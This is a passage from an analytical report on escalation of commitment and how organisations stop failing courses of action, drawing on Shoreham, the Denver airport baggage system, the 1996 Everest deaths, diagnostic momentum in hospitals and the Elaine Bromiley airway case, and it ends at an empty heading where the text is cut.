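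## The Shoreham nuclear plant and the Denver airport baggage system

The students in Staw's experiment decided alone, on paper, with nothing of their own at stake. Large projects often outlast the people who approved them, so one manager's wish to defend an old choice can't explain decades of spending. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, noted that nearly all research on escalation had concerned individuals. They studied the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island to find out how an organisation becomes committed to a failing project and how it withdraws.

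### Shoreham, 1966 to 1989

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), a private utility, announced the Shoreham plant in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion, and the plant never went into commercial service. US consumer prices nearly quadrupled in that time, which alone would have raised the cost to a little under $300 million.

Ross and Staw explain the persistence with a temporal model, in which different forces keep a project going at different stages. The first is the project's economics. In the late 1960s, demand for electricity was growing fast and nuclear power looked cheap, so building the plant was a reasonable investment. Psychological forces come next, when bad news arrives and the executives who chose the plant want to defend their decision. Social forces follow, because the company has promised the plant to investors,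 regulators and the public and would lose face by giving up.

Structural forces come last, when the company's finances and other people's incomes depend on the project. The South Shore Press opinion column *Cautionary Tale of Long Island's Last Big Power Project* calls Shoreham a "cash cow" for the construction unions and lists the county, the town and the school district among those that received tax money from it.

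If the model is right, replacing the executives who chose a plant might stop the project at the second stage but would do little at the fourth. Ross and Staw report that Shoreham supported the model, but one plant is weak evidence that the forces act in sequence. The school district presumably wanted the plant's taxes from the start, and the executives still had reputations to protect at the end, so the forces may have accumulated instead of replacing one another.

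Two events gave LILCO strong reasons to reconsider. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, federal regulators ordered numerous design changes, and according to the column, crews tore out finished work and rebuilt it. Regulators also began to require emergency plans for the area around each plant. In 1983 Suffolk County, where Shoreham stands, decided that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in a plan. Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county. Without a plan LILCO might never get a licence, but it had nearly finished the plant, and the company might not have survived abandoning it and writing off billions of dollars. LILCO drew up its own evacuation plan and carried on.

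### Money the company could still recover

For Long Island as a whole, the money spent building Shoreham was a sunk cost, because no later decision could get it back. LILCO's spending was not entirely sunk, because a utility can recover what it spends on a plant by charging its customers, and how much it recovers may depend on what it does next.

US regulators let utilities recover only the costs that managers had incurred prudently. In August 1982, for example, Houston Lighting & Power abandoned the Allens Creek 1 reactor. The Texas utilities commission decided the company should have cancelled it at least two and a half years earlier, and disallowed $166 million of the $362 million the company wanted to recover.

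Suppose a utility has spent $3 billion on a plant and needs another $0.5 billion to finish it. The plant has a 40% chance of getting a licence, and if it does, its power will be worth $1 billion more than it costs to produce. Regulators will let the utility charge customers for the full $3.5 billion if the plant opens, but for only $1.5 billion if it doesn't.

| | Worth to the region | Worth to the company |
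|---|---|---|
| Finish | 40% of 1, less 0.5 = −$0.1 billion | 40% of 3.5, plus 60% of 1.5, less 0.5 = $1.8 billion |
| Stop | 0 | $1.5 billion |
| Better choice | Stop | Finish |

The company is better off finishing a plant that the region would be better off abandoning, even if nobody in the company is biased.

Shoreham's end fits this explanation. In 1989 LILCO agreed with New York State to abandon the plant. A state authority would take it over for one dollar, and LILCO would get higher electricity rates, so Long Island's customers still paid for a plant that gave them no power. The company in the example would also stop if somebody offered it more than $1.8 billion, even if its managers' thinking had not changed.

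Incentives don't rule out bias, however. LILCO's estimates kept rising, and each time the company judged the remaining work worth paying for. Repeatedly underestimating the cost to finish could reflect optimism, but managers seeking approval for a project also have a reason to give low figures. Comparing utilities with half-built plants in different states would help separate bias from incentives. If incentives explain most of the persistence, utilities should have cancelled sooner where regulators let them recover the cost of a cancelled plant.

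### Denver, 1992 to 1995

Denver took much less time to change course. Its new airport covered 53 square miles, twice the area of Manhattan, and by 1992 the planners had realised they couldn't leave baggage handling to the individual airlines. The city hired BAE Automated Systems to build a computerised system for the whole airport, in which small carts would carry bags along miles of track.

The airport was due to open in October 1993. The city postponed the opening to December, then March, then May 1994. In a test in front of reporters that spring, carts jammed and bags ended up torn or on the floor. The city then stopped naming an opening date.

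*De-escalating Information Technology Projects* (Montealegre and Keil, 2000) divides the city's change of course into four phases: recognising the problem, re-examining the existing plan, searching for an alternative and carrying out an exit. The public failure made the problem hard to deny. To re-examine the plan, the city brought in Logplan, a German consulting firm that had not designed the system. In August 1994 the city ordered a conventional backup system of tugs and carts for about $50 million. The airport opened in February 1995, and a much smaller version of the automated system served mainly United Airlines' departing passengers.

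The Denver airport cost three times its original budget and opened a year and a half late, according to *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational* (Zulkey, 2023). Nicholas Berente, a professor of information technology whom Zulkey interviewed, said the project "ended up being very politicized".

Politics probably also helped to end the commitment. Each day of delay cost the city about $1 million, so the backup would pay for itself if it brought the opening forward by seven weeks. The mayor could also give up most of the automated system and still deliver an airport. LILCO had no such choice, because a utility can't open only part of a reactor.

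The four phases describe what happened in Denver fairly well, but they don't explain why it happened. Any organisation that changes course deliberately has to notice a problem, think again, find something else to do and then do it. To learn which of these steps leads organisations to change course, researchers would need projects whose managers took the same steps and carried on regardless.

*Cutting Your Losses*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, draws lessons from more than 40 IT projects that Keil and Montealegre examined over eight years. That is a much broader base than one airport, but all of them were cases of escalation. The sample would therefore exclude projects that ran into trouble, continued and turned out well, as well as those that managers dropped at the first bad report. American utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors they had ordered, and few of those cancellations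 are well known as examples of good judgment.

### Managers with a failing product

Experimenters can remove the politics and contracts and make sure that continuing is a mistake. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, gave senior executives a case about a new product that had failed after launch and asked whether to keep it. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, used a similar case with 142 MBA students and mid-level managers.

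In the 2006 version, a company considers spending $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved valve for trucks. Two years after the launch, the valve's market share is well below the forecast because of a production problem that nobody can correct. The company can drop the valve and sell the equipment for a guaranteed sum, substantially more than the expected value of continuing. Staw's students had no such figures showing that continuing was a mistake.

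| Participants | Number | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Senior executives, 1997, depending on the condition | | 45% to 100% |
| Control group, 1997 | 41 | 34% |
| Academic experts, 1997 | 20 | 0% |
| Students and managers, 2006 | 130 | 52% |
| Control group, 2006 | 20 | 40% |

The experts show that the figures pointed clearly to stopping. But more than a third of the people in the two control groups also continued, so some of the persistence in the other groups may have come from misreading the figures or not wanting to give up a product, regardless of what had happened before. The 2006 control group saw slightly different figures from the main group, so the 12-point difference between them can't be taken as the effect of commitment.

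Biyalogorsky and colleagues tested whether people continue with a product because they made the first decision or because they still believe in it. Some participants decided for themselves whether to launch the product. They were told that a success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management, and those who launched became the valve's brand manager. Others gave their opinions anonymously to a boss, who made the decision. These participants then spent the next two years on another project.

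The people who had made the decision continued more often. But after the researchers controlled for each person's current view of the valve's prospects, responsibility no longer made a significant difference (*p* = 0.12). They concluded that participants continued mainly because they had formed a favourable first impression and had not revised it enough after the bad news. People who never approved the launch can also have that impression.

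This is a plausible alternative to self-justification, but the evidence has two weaknesses. Only 39 of the 130 participants were in the group without responsibility, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Participants also estimated the valve's prospects after deciding whether to continue. Like the pilots who overestimated visibility in Wiegmann and Goh's simulator, they may have adjusted the estimate to suit the decision.

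### Stopping rules and new decision-makers

Boulding and colleagues also tested five ways of getting executives to stop. Better information helped little, even when it included how uncertain the market was or what the company could earn by using the money elsewhere. The executives distorted what they read, making the launch look more successful than it was. Asking them at the launch to set their own rule for stopping didn't help much either.

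Two methods worked better. In one, the executives committed at the launch to a predetermined rule. In the other, which worked marginally better than the first, a new person decided whether to stop or continue. Neither reduced persistence to the level of the control group.

An earlier experiment had been more favourable to targets that people set for themselves. Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several de-escalation methods and found three most effective: setting minimum targets that would trigger a change of policy if missed, making a bad outcome less threatening, and judging managers on how they decided instead of on the result. But FORRT lists a failed replication of this experiment, so the findings are less secure. Executives may also set themselves lenient rules, or find reasons why a rule doesn't apply when the time comes. A rule fixed by someone else leaves them less room for leniency,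 but they may still find reasons not to apply it.

Judging managers on how they decide makes sense even if nobody is biased. Suppose a manager will lose her job if her project fails, and the project has a 20% chance of success. She will certainly lose her job if she stops but has a 20% chance of keeping it if she continues, so she will want to continue however much of the company's money that takes. Her employer can remove this incentive by letting her keep her job if she stops at the right time.

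The evidence from working organisations is mixed. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management of Escalation*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, tested two recommendations in a real organisation. It found conditional support for giving the later decision to someone who had not made the first one, but none for reducing the risk of project failure. *Escalation of commitment and CEO departures*, by Chulkov and Barron, looked for signs of abandoned commitments in data on more than 3,000 US firms from 1992 to 2018. It found significant changes in the financial statements that firms published after chief executives left unexpectedly.

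This is consistent with new leaders finding it easier to stop. But a board that dismisses a chief executive over a failing project may already have decided to end it, and a new chief executive has a reason to declare losses early, while people will still blame the predecessor for them.

If Biyalogorsky and colleagues are right about first impressions, it also matters where the new decision-maker comes from. A deputy who has spent two years reading the same hopeful forecasts would already share the previous decision-maker's belief in the project. Denver turned to an outside firm, which had less reason to think well of the baggage system.

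Any method that makes people stop more often will sometimes make them stop too soon. *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (Heath, 1995) reports a laboratory study with real money in which people sometimes stopped investing because of what they had already spent, even when the future benefits exceeded the remaining costs. Heath proposed that people set a mental budget for each type of expense, track their spending against it and resist going over.

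The firm described at the start of this report had spent 80 on a project with an even chance of being worth 50. If its budget was also 80, a manager who refuses to exceed it will stop there. Finishing the project is worth 25 on average, so if the firm has nothing better to do with the money, stopping saves it 5 when finishing would cost another 30, but costs it 15 when finishing would cost only another 10. The manager can't distinguish these cases using the budget, which limits only total spending. A limit of 25 on the remaining cost would distinguish them.

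## Everest in 1996 and the fixed turnaround time

A turnaround time is an hour, agreed before the climb, at which climbers turn back wherever they are, so that they have enough daylight, bottled oxygen and strength left for the descent. It limits the losses still to come, which a budget for total spending does not. On 10 May 1996, two guided teams on Mount Everest had such an hour in mind, but most of their members kept climbing after it. Five of them died in a storm on the way down, including both leaders, Rob Hall and Scott Fischer.

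### Time to get down

Roberto (2005), in *Teaching Business Leadership Using Non-Business Case Studies*, describes the usual schedule. Climbers leave the highest camp, at about 7,900 metres, during the night. They hope to reach the summit by midday and return to their tents before sunset, about 18 hours after setting out. A climber who starts at midnight and reaches the summit at midday therefore has six hours for the descent. Darkness fell soon after 6 pm, so a climber who reached the top at 2 pm, the standard turnaround time, had about four hours of light left, and one who got there at 4 pm had about two.

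A climber 100 metres from the summit has almost finished the ascent, which makes it easy to overlook that most of the danger is still to come, as it is on a bad approach to a runway. Firth, Zheng and colleagues (2008) found in *Mortality on Mount Everest, 1921-2006* that of 94 people who died after climbing above 8,000 metres, 53 died on the way down from the summit and only 9 on the way up.

A rule based on the clock also requires little judgment, which helps because climbers think less clearly at that height. In *Into Thin Air*, an article about the expedition he joined as Hall's client, Krakauer recalls trying to save his oxygen by asking a guide, Andy Harris, to turn it off. Harris opened the valve fully by mistake and drained the tank.

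### The afternoon of 10 May

The accounts disagree about the turnaround time. According to Roberto, Fischer spoke of a "two o'clock rule", and Hall lectured his clients on keeping to a turnaround time however close they were to the summit. In *1996* (Viesturs and Roberts, 2006), Ed Viesturs, who had guided on Everest with Hall and was there that spring with an IMAX film team, also remembered Hall as firm about it. But according to LitCharts' study guide to Krakauer's *Into Thin Air*, Hall suggested either 1 pm or 2 pm and never settled on one. Three of his clients, Hutchison, Kasischke and Taske, assumed it was 1 pm and turned back when they saw that they couldn't reach the summit by then.

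Most of the times below come from Krakauer and from Viesturs and Roberts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About midnight | The teams leave the high camp |
| Late morning | Hutchison, Kasischke and Taske turn back |
| 1:17 pm | Krakauer starts down from the summit |
| About 1:30 | He finds some 20 people waiting below the Hillary Step, a 40-foot cliff near the top that climbers go up one at a time |
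| 2:00 | Most of the climbers are still on their way up |
| After 2:30 | Krakauer reaches the South Summit, a lower point on the ridge, and is soon in cloud and light snow |
| 3:40 | Fischer reaches the summit |
| 4:00 | Doug Hansen, a client, reaches the summit with Hall's help |
| About 4:30 | Hall radios that he and Hansen are in trouble and need oxygen |

Viesturs and Roberts put Hall's arrival at the summit well after 3 pm, but Krakauer's article suggests it was earlier. Some time before reaching the South Summit on his way down, Krakauer met Hall at the top of the Step with Yasuko Namba, a client who was then 40 minutes from the summit. If Hall kept pace with her, he was probably on top by about 3 pm and then waited roughly an hour for Hansen, during which he could have reconsidered.

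Accounts of the weather also differ. According to a Macmillan textbook, dark clouds were sweeping in while Krakauer waited at the Step, and the climbers still going up were "willfully flouting safety rules". Krakauer wrote that the clouds looked harmless, like those that rose from the valley almost every day. The summit was still in sunshine when snow began to fall on Krakauer lower down. The climbers at the summit could have known from their watches that they were late, but they had much less warning of the storm.

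### Why they kept going

Roberto's *Lessons from Everest* (2002) explains the disaster in terms of individual decisions, group dynamics and the complexity of the expeditions. His 2005 article lists three biases that may have affected the climbers: the sunk cost effect, overconfidence and too much attention to recent events.

The completion effect fits the climbers' decisions better than sunk cost does. Hall charged $65,000, not counting flights and equipment, and his clients had spent weeks getting used to the altitude. Hansen, who arrived last, had come at a large discount, though he had presumably also paid for an earlier attempt in 1995. The three who turned back had spent the same weeks on the mountain as the others, but they were still well short of the summit when they decided, whereas the people at the Hillary Step were only 250 feet below it.

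Hall had also taken 39 people to the top since 1990, which encouraged confidence. Firth and colleagues found that 2.7% of climbers (not counting Sherpas) died while descending from the summit by the standard routes. At that rate, a guide would have about a one-in-three chance of getting all 39 clients down alive, so Hall's record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. According to BloombergQuint, several years of good weather had made the guides even more confident. Roberto (2016) adds that carrying bottled oxygen can create a false sense of security.

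In *Destructive goal pursuit*, Kayes calls the harm that pursuing a goal can do "goalodicy". He argues that reaching the summit had become part of the climbers' identity, so turning back threatened their sense of who they were as well as the fee they had paid. Hansen seems to fit this account, since he told Krakauer that he had thought about the summit every day since 1995. But most people who spend two months on Everest probably care a great deal about reaching the top, including those who turn back. Researchers could test the idea by asking climbers beforehand how much the summit means to them, then recording who turns back.

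Elmes and Barry (1999), in *Deliverance, Denial, and the Death Zone*, connect changes in high-altitude climbing with narcissism in the teams and with regression, a slide into childlike dependence. Clients did depend on their guides, but direct testimony supports Roberto's simpler explanation that people were reluctant to challenge their leaders. Neil Beidleman, a guide on Fischer's team, had serious doubts about climbing well past midday, but he saw himself as the third guide and didn't tell Fischer to turn round. His colleague Anatoli Boukreev played down his own worries about the leaders' plans. Both men described their doubts after the deaths, and may have remembered them as stronger than they were.

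Hall had told his team at Base Camp that his word on the mountain would be "absolute law, beyond appeal", so that clients wouldn't argue when he ordered them down. The speech created a steep authority gradient, and when Hall himself was late, nobody challenged him. Some climbers also encouraged each other. Krakauer, though desperate to get down, congratulated the people filing past him at the Step and shouted to an exhausted Hansen that he was sure to reach the summit.

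Summit fever is climbers' name for the urge to reach the top despite the danger, and Viesturs thinks it spreads between teams. He writes that if eight climbers head up, they pull ten more with them. On 8 May his film team was ahead of the others but turned back because the weather looked unsettled. On the way down they met Hall and Fischer, who were still heading up, and the two leaders' surprise made the film team wonder whether they were missing their chance. Seeing other teams climb is some evidence that conditions are good, but it is poor evidence if those teams are also following somebody else.

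The film team's decision to wait doesn't prove they had better judgment, because they needed clear weather for the film, had food stored lower down, and expected at least two more weeks before the monsoon. They reached the summit on 23 May, Viesturs at 10 am.

### The storm and the queue

Viesturs believes Hall and Fischer might have got away with their late arrival if the storm had not come. Moore and Semple (2006) reconstructed the conditions that day in *Weather And Death On Mount Everest*. Few had studied the mountain's weather before then. According to Science News' *Killer weather on Mount Everest*, the wind dropped on the evening of 9 May, and near-hurricane-force winds hit the mountain the following afternoon. Falling air pressure also reduced the oxygen climbers could take in. Three Indian climbers died in the same storm on the north side.

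Turning around by 2 pm would not have kept everyone out of the storm. Krakauer left the summit at 1:17 and was still caught in the snow, partly because he had to wait above the Step while late climbers came up the rope he needed. He took more than an hour to get down to the South Summit, and his oxygen ran out on the way.

But most deaths on Everest happen without such a storm. Firth and colleagues examined deaths in May from 1975 to 2006 and judged that worsening weather played a part in 14 of the 56.

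The queue formed because three teams had chosen the same day, and at least 40 climbers set out. Yet Huey, Carroll and colleagues (2020), in *Mountaineers on Mount Everest*, found no sign that crowding made recent summit attempts more dangerous. In 2019, two-thirds of the attempts took place on two days. On the busier day, 396 people attempted the summit, about ten times as many as on 10 May 1996. The death rate was 1.0% on those two days and 1.2% on the others.

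That doesn't rule out crowding as a cause in 1996. Climbers wait for good weather and go at once, so the benefit of the weather may hide the harm done by the queue. Fixed ropes now cover much of the route, and forecasts are better. Among first-time climbers who reached the summit, 9 of 147 (6.1%) died on the descent in 1995–99, compared with 7 of 816 (0.9%) in 2015–19. An hour's delay is probably less dangerous for someone who reaches the queue early in the morning with oxygen to spare.

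### Who could waive the rule

A climber who waits until 2 pm to consider turning back may by then have the summit in sight. Fischer's rule, as Roberto describes it, should have applied sooner, because climbers were to turn back once it was clear that they could not reach the top by 2 pm. Anyone at the back of the queue at 1:30 could have worked out that they would not make it in time. Viesturs, watching through a telescope from a camp far below, estimated at 2 pm that the climbers would not reach the summit until 3 or 4. He was right about Fischer and Hansen, but he had no direct radio contact with the teams.

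The leaders had the authority to enforce the rule, but both had reasons not to. Hall had failed to get anybody to the top in 1995, and another failure would have been bad for business. He had talked Hansen into coming back and, according to Viesturs, had all but guaranteed him the summit. Fischer was trying to establish himself as an Everest guide and needed successful clients, especially Sandy Hill Pittman, who was writing daily reports for an NBC website. Fischer was also ill, probably with swelling of the brain, but because he was the leader, nobody had the authority to order him down.

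In 1995, Hansen had turned back only 330 feet below the summit on a climb led by Hall, so being close to the top can't fully explain why they continued in 1996. By then Hall had stronger personal reasons to want Hansen to succeed. He also had good reason to worry about the descent, because in 1995 Viesturs had needed to shout at Hansen to keep him moving on the way down. The comparison involves only one client, though, and deep snow may have made the 1995 decision to turn back easier.

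Hall might have found the rule harder to break if someone at Base Camp had needed to approve any exception. That person would have had more oxygen and would not have been standing on the summit waiting for Hansen. Bringing in a new decision-maker helped in the experiment by Boulding and colleagues. Hall could have asked, since he spoke to Base Camp by radio from the summit. Fischer had no working radio, so his team would have needed to treat silence as a refusal.

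### Whether an earlier hour would save lives

Firth and colleagues compared the times at which survivors and those who later died had reached the summit.

| Share who had reached the summit | Survivors | Those who died |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 8–9 am | 11 am–noon |
| Half | 9–10 am | 1–2 pm |
| Three-quarters | 11 am–noon | 4–5 pm |

At least half of those who died had reached the summit before 2 pm, so a 2 pm turnaround rule would not have turned them back even if perfectly enforced. A noon limit would have turned back up to three-quarters of them, along with up to a quarter of the survivors. If 2% of people who reach the summit die on the way down, then for every 1,000 of them, a noon limit would stop about 15 who would have died and 245 who would have got down safely. That is roughly 16 survivors turned back for each death it might prevent.

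This calculation probably overstates how effective the limit would be. Some climbers arrive late because they are already ill, and turning back doesn't always save them. Of the 94 deaths above 8,000 metres, 16 happened after the climber had turned back below the summit. But lateness can also warn of illness. Profound fatigue was the most common symptom among those who died, and a climber who has fallen behind schedule may be sick without realising it, as Fischer seems to have been. A strict time limit could send such a climber down before anyone recognised the illness.

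There appears to be no direct evidence on whether teams that enforce a turnaround time fare better. Neither Firth and colleagues nor Huey and colleagues compared teams by the turnaround time they set or by whether they kept to it. Researchers could ask each team to register its turnaround time before leaving the high camp, then record who turned back, who reached the summit and who died. They would also need to account for oxygen supplies and clients' strength, because leaders who are strict about time may be careful about those things too.

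## Diagnoses left unquestioned and airway attempts repeated

The late climbers on Everest could see from their watches that they were behind schedule. Doctors treating a patient for the wrong disease may get no such warning, because they chose the tests and treatment to suit a diagnosis they had already accepted. Even a doctor working alone can fall into premature closure, which means no longer considering reasonable alternatives once one diagnosis seems to fit. In diagnostic momentum, a tentative diagnosis is treated as more certain as it passes from one clinician to the next.

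### A label passed from shift to shift

*An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015) follows one patient's diagnosis through a hospital. Mull and colleagues call their account both a case and a scenario, so they may have arranged some details for teaching. The patient, who spoke only Spanish, came to an emergency department after two months of worsening breathlessness. She also had a cough and had lost weight. Her son gave the history without an interpreter and didn't know what medication she took for her rheumatoid arthritis.

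| Clinician | What they had to go on | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency resident | The son's history, a blood test that suggested heart failure, a first reading of the chest X-ray | Ordered a diuretic and handed over a woman with "hypertension, diabetes, and heart failure" |
| Night resident, with six other admissions | That summary and a quick examination; the emergency resident and the son had left | Listed heart failure with no alternatives and cited the blood test and X-ray as confirmation |
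| Day resident and attending (senior) physician | The night resident's account | Ordered an ultrasound scan of the heart |
| Two junior residents, day 3 | The final X-ray report, which mentioned faint, scattered opacities | Suggested lung disease, then dropped the idea when the attending physician dismissed it |
| Night team, day 3 | Worsening cough and oxygen levels | Added a steroid, an antibiotic and an inhaled drug |
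| Day team, day 4 | Old medication lists, the heart scan and a CT scan of the chest | Considered tuberculosis and other lung diseases |

The emergency resident's summary left out the arthritis, the weight loss and the gaps in the medication history. It also listed heart failure among the patient's existing conditions, although nobody in the emergency department had been able to confirm this. The arthritis mattered because she had been taking infliximab for it, a drug that suppresses the immune system and makes tuberculosis more likely. The heart scan, lost in a cardiologist's reading queue since the first day, was normal.

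She went into respiratory failure during an examination of her airways, and doctors found a large clot in her lungs. A day later a laboratory test pointed to tuberculosis, and she died two weeks after that. An earlier diagnosis might not have saved her, because the clot may have had a separate cause. The ordering software had defaulted to the wrong form of heparin, a drug that prevents clots, and nobody had noticed.

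By the third day several doctors had recorded or accepted heart failure, which could look like strong agreement. Suppose heart failure and one other disease are equally likely, and each doctor picks the right one 80% of the time. If three doctors reach the same diagnosis independently, there is a 98% chance that it is right, compared with 80% if two of them copied the first. A doctor reading the chart may not be able to tell whether the earlier diagnoses were independent or copied, and Mull and colleagues think that copy-and-paste records and frequent handovers make the problem worse.

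The attending physician told the junior residents that heart failure is a clinical diagnosis, one that a doctor makes from symptoms and examination. That made it hard for an X-ray to count against the diagnosis. But the symptoms were also evidence, and they had not improved.

### One hundred diagnostic errors

Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine*, studied 100 errors found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. They read the records and interviewed the clinicians where they could. Ninety of the errors injured the patient, and 33 patients died.

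Cognitive factors contributed to 74 of the errors and system-related factors, such as poor communication, to 65. According to *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, 28% of the cases were purely cognitive, 19% were purely system-related and 7% were nobody's fault. The remaining 46% involved both, as the heart failure case did. Premature closure was the most common single cause. Inadequate knowledge was uncommon, which suggests that many of these doctors knew about the disease they missed.

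The finding is weaker than it sounds. Doctors who settle on a wrong diagnosis have, almost by definition, stopped considering the right one, so "premature closure" is partly another name for the error. The researchers also knew that each diagnosis had been wrong, and reviewers tend to find more bias when they know the outcome was bad. They counted about six contributing factors per case, so premature closure was rarely the only one. The sample also excludes doctors who stopped looking just as early but were right.

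*Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* used physicians' own explanations of their mistakes, which were also given in hindsight, and it too found premature closure among the most common causes.

An experiment could avoid these problems by giving doctors the same patient with a correct suggested diagnosis, a wrong one or none. If the doctors given the wrong suggestion did worse than those given none, the suggestion would be the cause. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* provides less direct evidence. In that study, doctors in their internship year handled 67 simulated emergencies and diagnosed 57 correctly, typically in about four minutes. Anchoring, or fixing on a first impression, was associated with slower diagnosis and with premature closure, but an intern's difficulty with a case could explain all three. The published estimate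 of the delay also lies outside its confidence interval, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Interruptions are another suspected cause, and Mull and colleagues include them among the pressures that lead to error. But the three experiments in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* did not show that interruptions impair diagnostic reasoning.

### When it is right to stop looking

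A doctor can act on a diagnosis while still doubting it. She can give a diuretic for heart failure and order a chest scan the same afternoon to check for other causes. A flight crew cannot land and divert at the same time, so keeping an alternative open is often easier in medicine than in flying.

A patient's response to treatment can also test the diagnosis. Suppose the chance of heart failure on admission is 80%, and three days of a diuretic, which removes excess fluid, help 85% of patients who have it and 30% of those who don't. If the patient is no better on the third day, the chance of heart failure has fallen to 46%. Starting the diuretic was reasonable, but a team that still assumes heart failure has learned too little from the failed treatment.

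Doctors still have to stop looking for other diagnoses at some point. Mull and colleagues cite one study in which 6% of admitting diagnoses were wrong, and put diagnostic error overall at 10% to 20%. Most diagnoses are therefore right, and questioning every one would mean more scans, more procedures and later treatment. Some of those procedures are dangerous, as the patient's respiratory failure shows. Whether a doctor stopped too early depends on how likely the alternatives were, how bad it would be to miss them, and how much risk, delay and expense the next test would involve. Rereading an X-ray takes a few minutes, so the attending physician had little reason not to do it.

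### Elaine Bromiley, 29 March 2005

RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported on a patient in an operating theatre whose breathing tube had gone into her food pipe. A junior doctor told investigators that the senior anaesthetist refused to take it out because he thought her airways had narrowed in a bronchospasm, as they had during an earlier operation. He also feared losing the airway if he removed the tube. The earlier bronchospasm was a sensible reason to suspect another, but it made the misplaced tube harder to recognise.

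The doctors treating Elaine Bromiley had less doubt about what was wrong. She was 37 and had gone to a private clinic for routine sinus surgery. At her husband's request, the clinic commissioned a no-blame review, *Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley* (Harmer, 2005).

Once she was under anaesthetic, the clinicians could not insert a laryngeal mask, a device that sits above the windpipe, and could get hardly any air into her lungs. Her blood oxygen saturation fell to 40%; a healthy level is above about 95%. They tried to intubate her, passing a tube into the windpipe, but could not see her larynx. Existing guidelines for this emergency called for supplying oxygen another way, if necessary by cutting into the windpipe through the front of the neck. But two consultant anaesthetists and a consultant ear, nose and throat surgeon kept trying to intubate her. Her saturation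 stayed at or below 40% for about 20 minutes.

According to *Accidents will happen*, from the medical defence organisation MDDUS, they finally inserted an intubating laryngeal mask at 9 am. They sent her to the recovery room, although Harmer thought she should have gone to intensive care. She never regained consciousness, as RCEMLearning's *Elaine Bromiley Case* records, and died on 11 April.

Harmer wrote that the clinicians "appeared to become oblivious to the passing of time". He thought that, with their skills, they could very easily have opened the windpipe, though he could not be certain it would have saved her. The theatre staff had a tracheostomy set ready for this and told him they were surprised that nobody used it.

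Her husband, Martin Bromiley, who had trained as a pilot, later corrected the timeline using evidence from the inquest. He added that one nurse had booked an intensive care bed, then cancelled it after seeing how the consultants reacted. Another had announced that the tracheostomy set was available, and the consultants had ignored her. The nurse booked the bed while the attempts were still going on, so the booking is better evidence that the nurses recognised the emergency than the surprise they described afterwards.

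Three senior doctors could each have asked whether to stop intubating, but all of them took part in the attempts. Bringing in someone new, as Boulding and colleagues did, may not help if the others ask the newcomer to try the same thing again.

### Three attempts, plus one

The consultants had guidelines but did not follow them, so a written plan was not enough. The current British version, *Difficult Airway Society 2025 guidelines for management of unanticipated difficult tracheal intubation* (2025), keeps a fixed sequence. Plan A is a tube in the windpipe, Plan B a device above it, Plan C a facemask and Plan D an emergency opening in the front of the neck.

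The Difficult Airway Society (2026), in a training drill for the guidelines, sets the current limit for Plan A at "3 + 1" intubation attempts, three by the anaesthetist and one by a more experienced colleague. If these fail, the anaesthetist says aloud that intubation has failed and that the team is moving to Plan B. If Plan B works, the default is to wake the patient.

Saying this aloud tells everyone in the room that the plan has changed. In the drill, staff open the neck kit as soon as Plan B has failed, while the anaesthetist tries a facemask. A nurse who fetched that kit in 2005 seemed to be overreacting, but under the drill she would be following the plan. The team also discusses what to say if the anaesthetist wants to keep trying, so they can practise speaking up beforehand. A senior doctor who arrives partway through hears which attempts have failed and whether the patient is getting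 oxygen, so she doesn't simply take over the next attempt.

The number of attempts matters because it is sometimes right to try again. *Association between video laryngoscope blade geometry and first-pass success during prehospital intubation* reports results for 283 patients whom crews intubated before arrival at hospital.

| Attempt | Patients still without a tube | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
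| First | 283 | 201 | 71% |
| Second | 82 | 69 | 84% |
| Third | 13 | 9 | 69% |

Four patients needed another kind of airway. *Structured correction after difficult direct laryngoscopy during prehospital rapid sequence intubation* covers a larger set of 2,431 patients. The first attempt failed in 176 of them, and 150 of those were intubated on a later attempt, so a clinician who stopped after one failure would usually be stopping too soon.

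Each failed intubation attempt is evidence that the next will fail too. If clinicians cannot intubate 1.5% of patients with the equipment they have, and each attempt works 75% of the time on everyone else, a third attempt has a 60% chance of working, a fourth 38% and a fifth 15%. Meanwhile, the patient may be short of oxygen. Repeated attempts can cause swelling and bleeding, and *When Our "Best" Isn't Good Enough* gives this as the reason American guidelines also advise limiting them. Having someone more experienced make the fourth attempt improves the odds if the earlier failures were due to the operator.

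However, a cap on attempts doesn't limit the time spent. In the study of 283 patients, the median intubation took about 31 seconds, but one took almost four minutes. The drill also allows 3 + 1 attempts at inserting the Plan B device. Harmer suggests that one person should keep the record and call out the elapsed time, which would address this.

The evidence that the cap saves lives is thin. *Difficult Airway Society 2015 guidelines for management of unanticipated difficult intubation* (Frerk, Mitchell and colleagues, 2015) relied on expert opinion where published evidence was lacking. The 2025 version drew on 1,241 papers but still used expert consensus to settle its recommendations. The emergency is hard to study because it is rare. *When Our "Best" Isn't Good Enough* cites estimates of 0.0019% to 0.04% of airways, so a hospital that manages 10,000 airways a year might see anywhere from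 one case every five years to four a year. Researchers could more easily run simulations in which intubation always fails, then compare how long teams with and without the drill take to move on from intubation.

Madden and Dua argue in *DAS 2025 Education Package* that guidelines improve safety only when they become routine behaviour. Clinicians downloaded the Difficult Airway Society's training materials more than 31,000 times in two months, but the download count doesn't show whether any of them now stop repeating airway attempts sooner.

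### Pausing over a diagnosis

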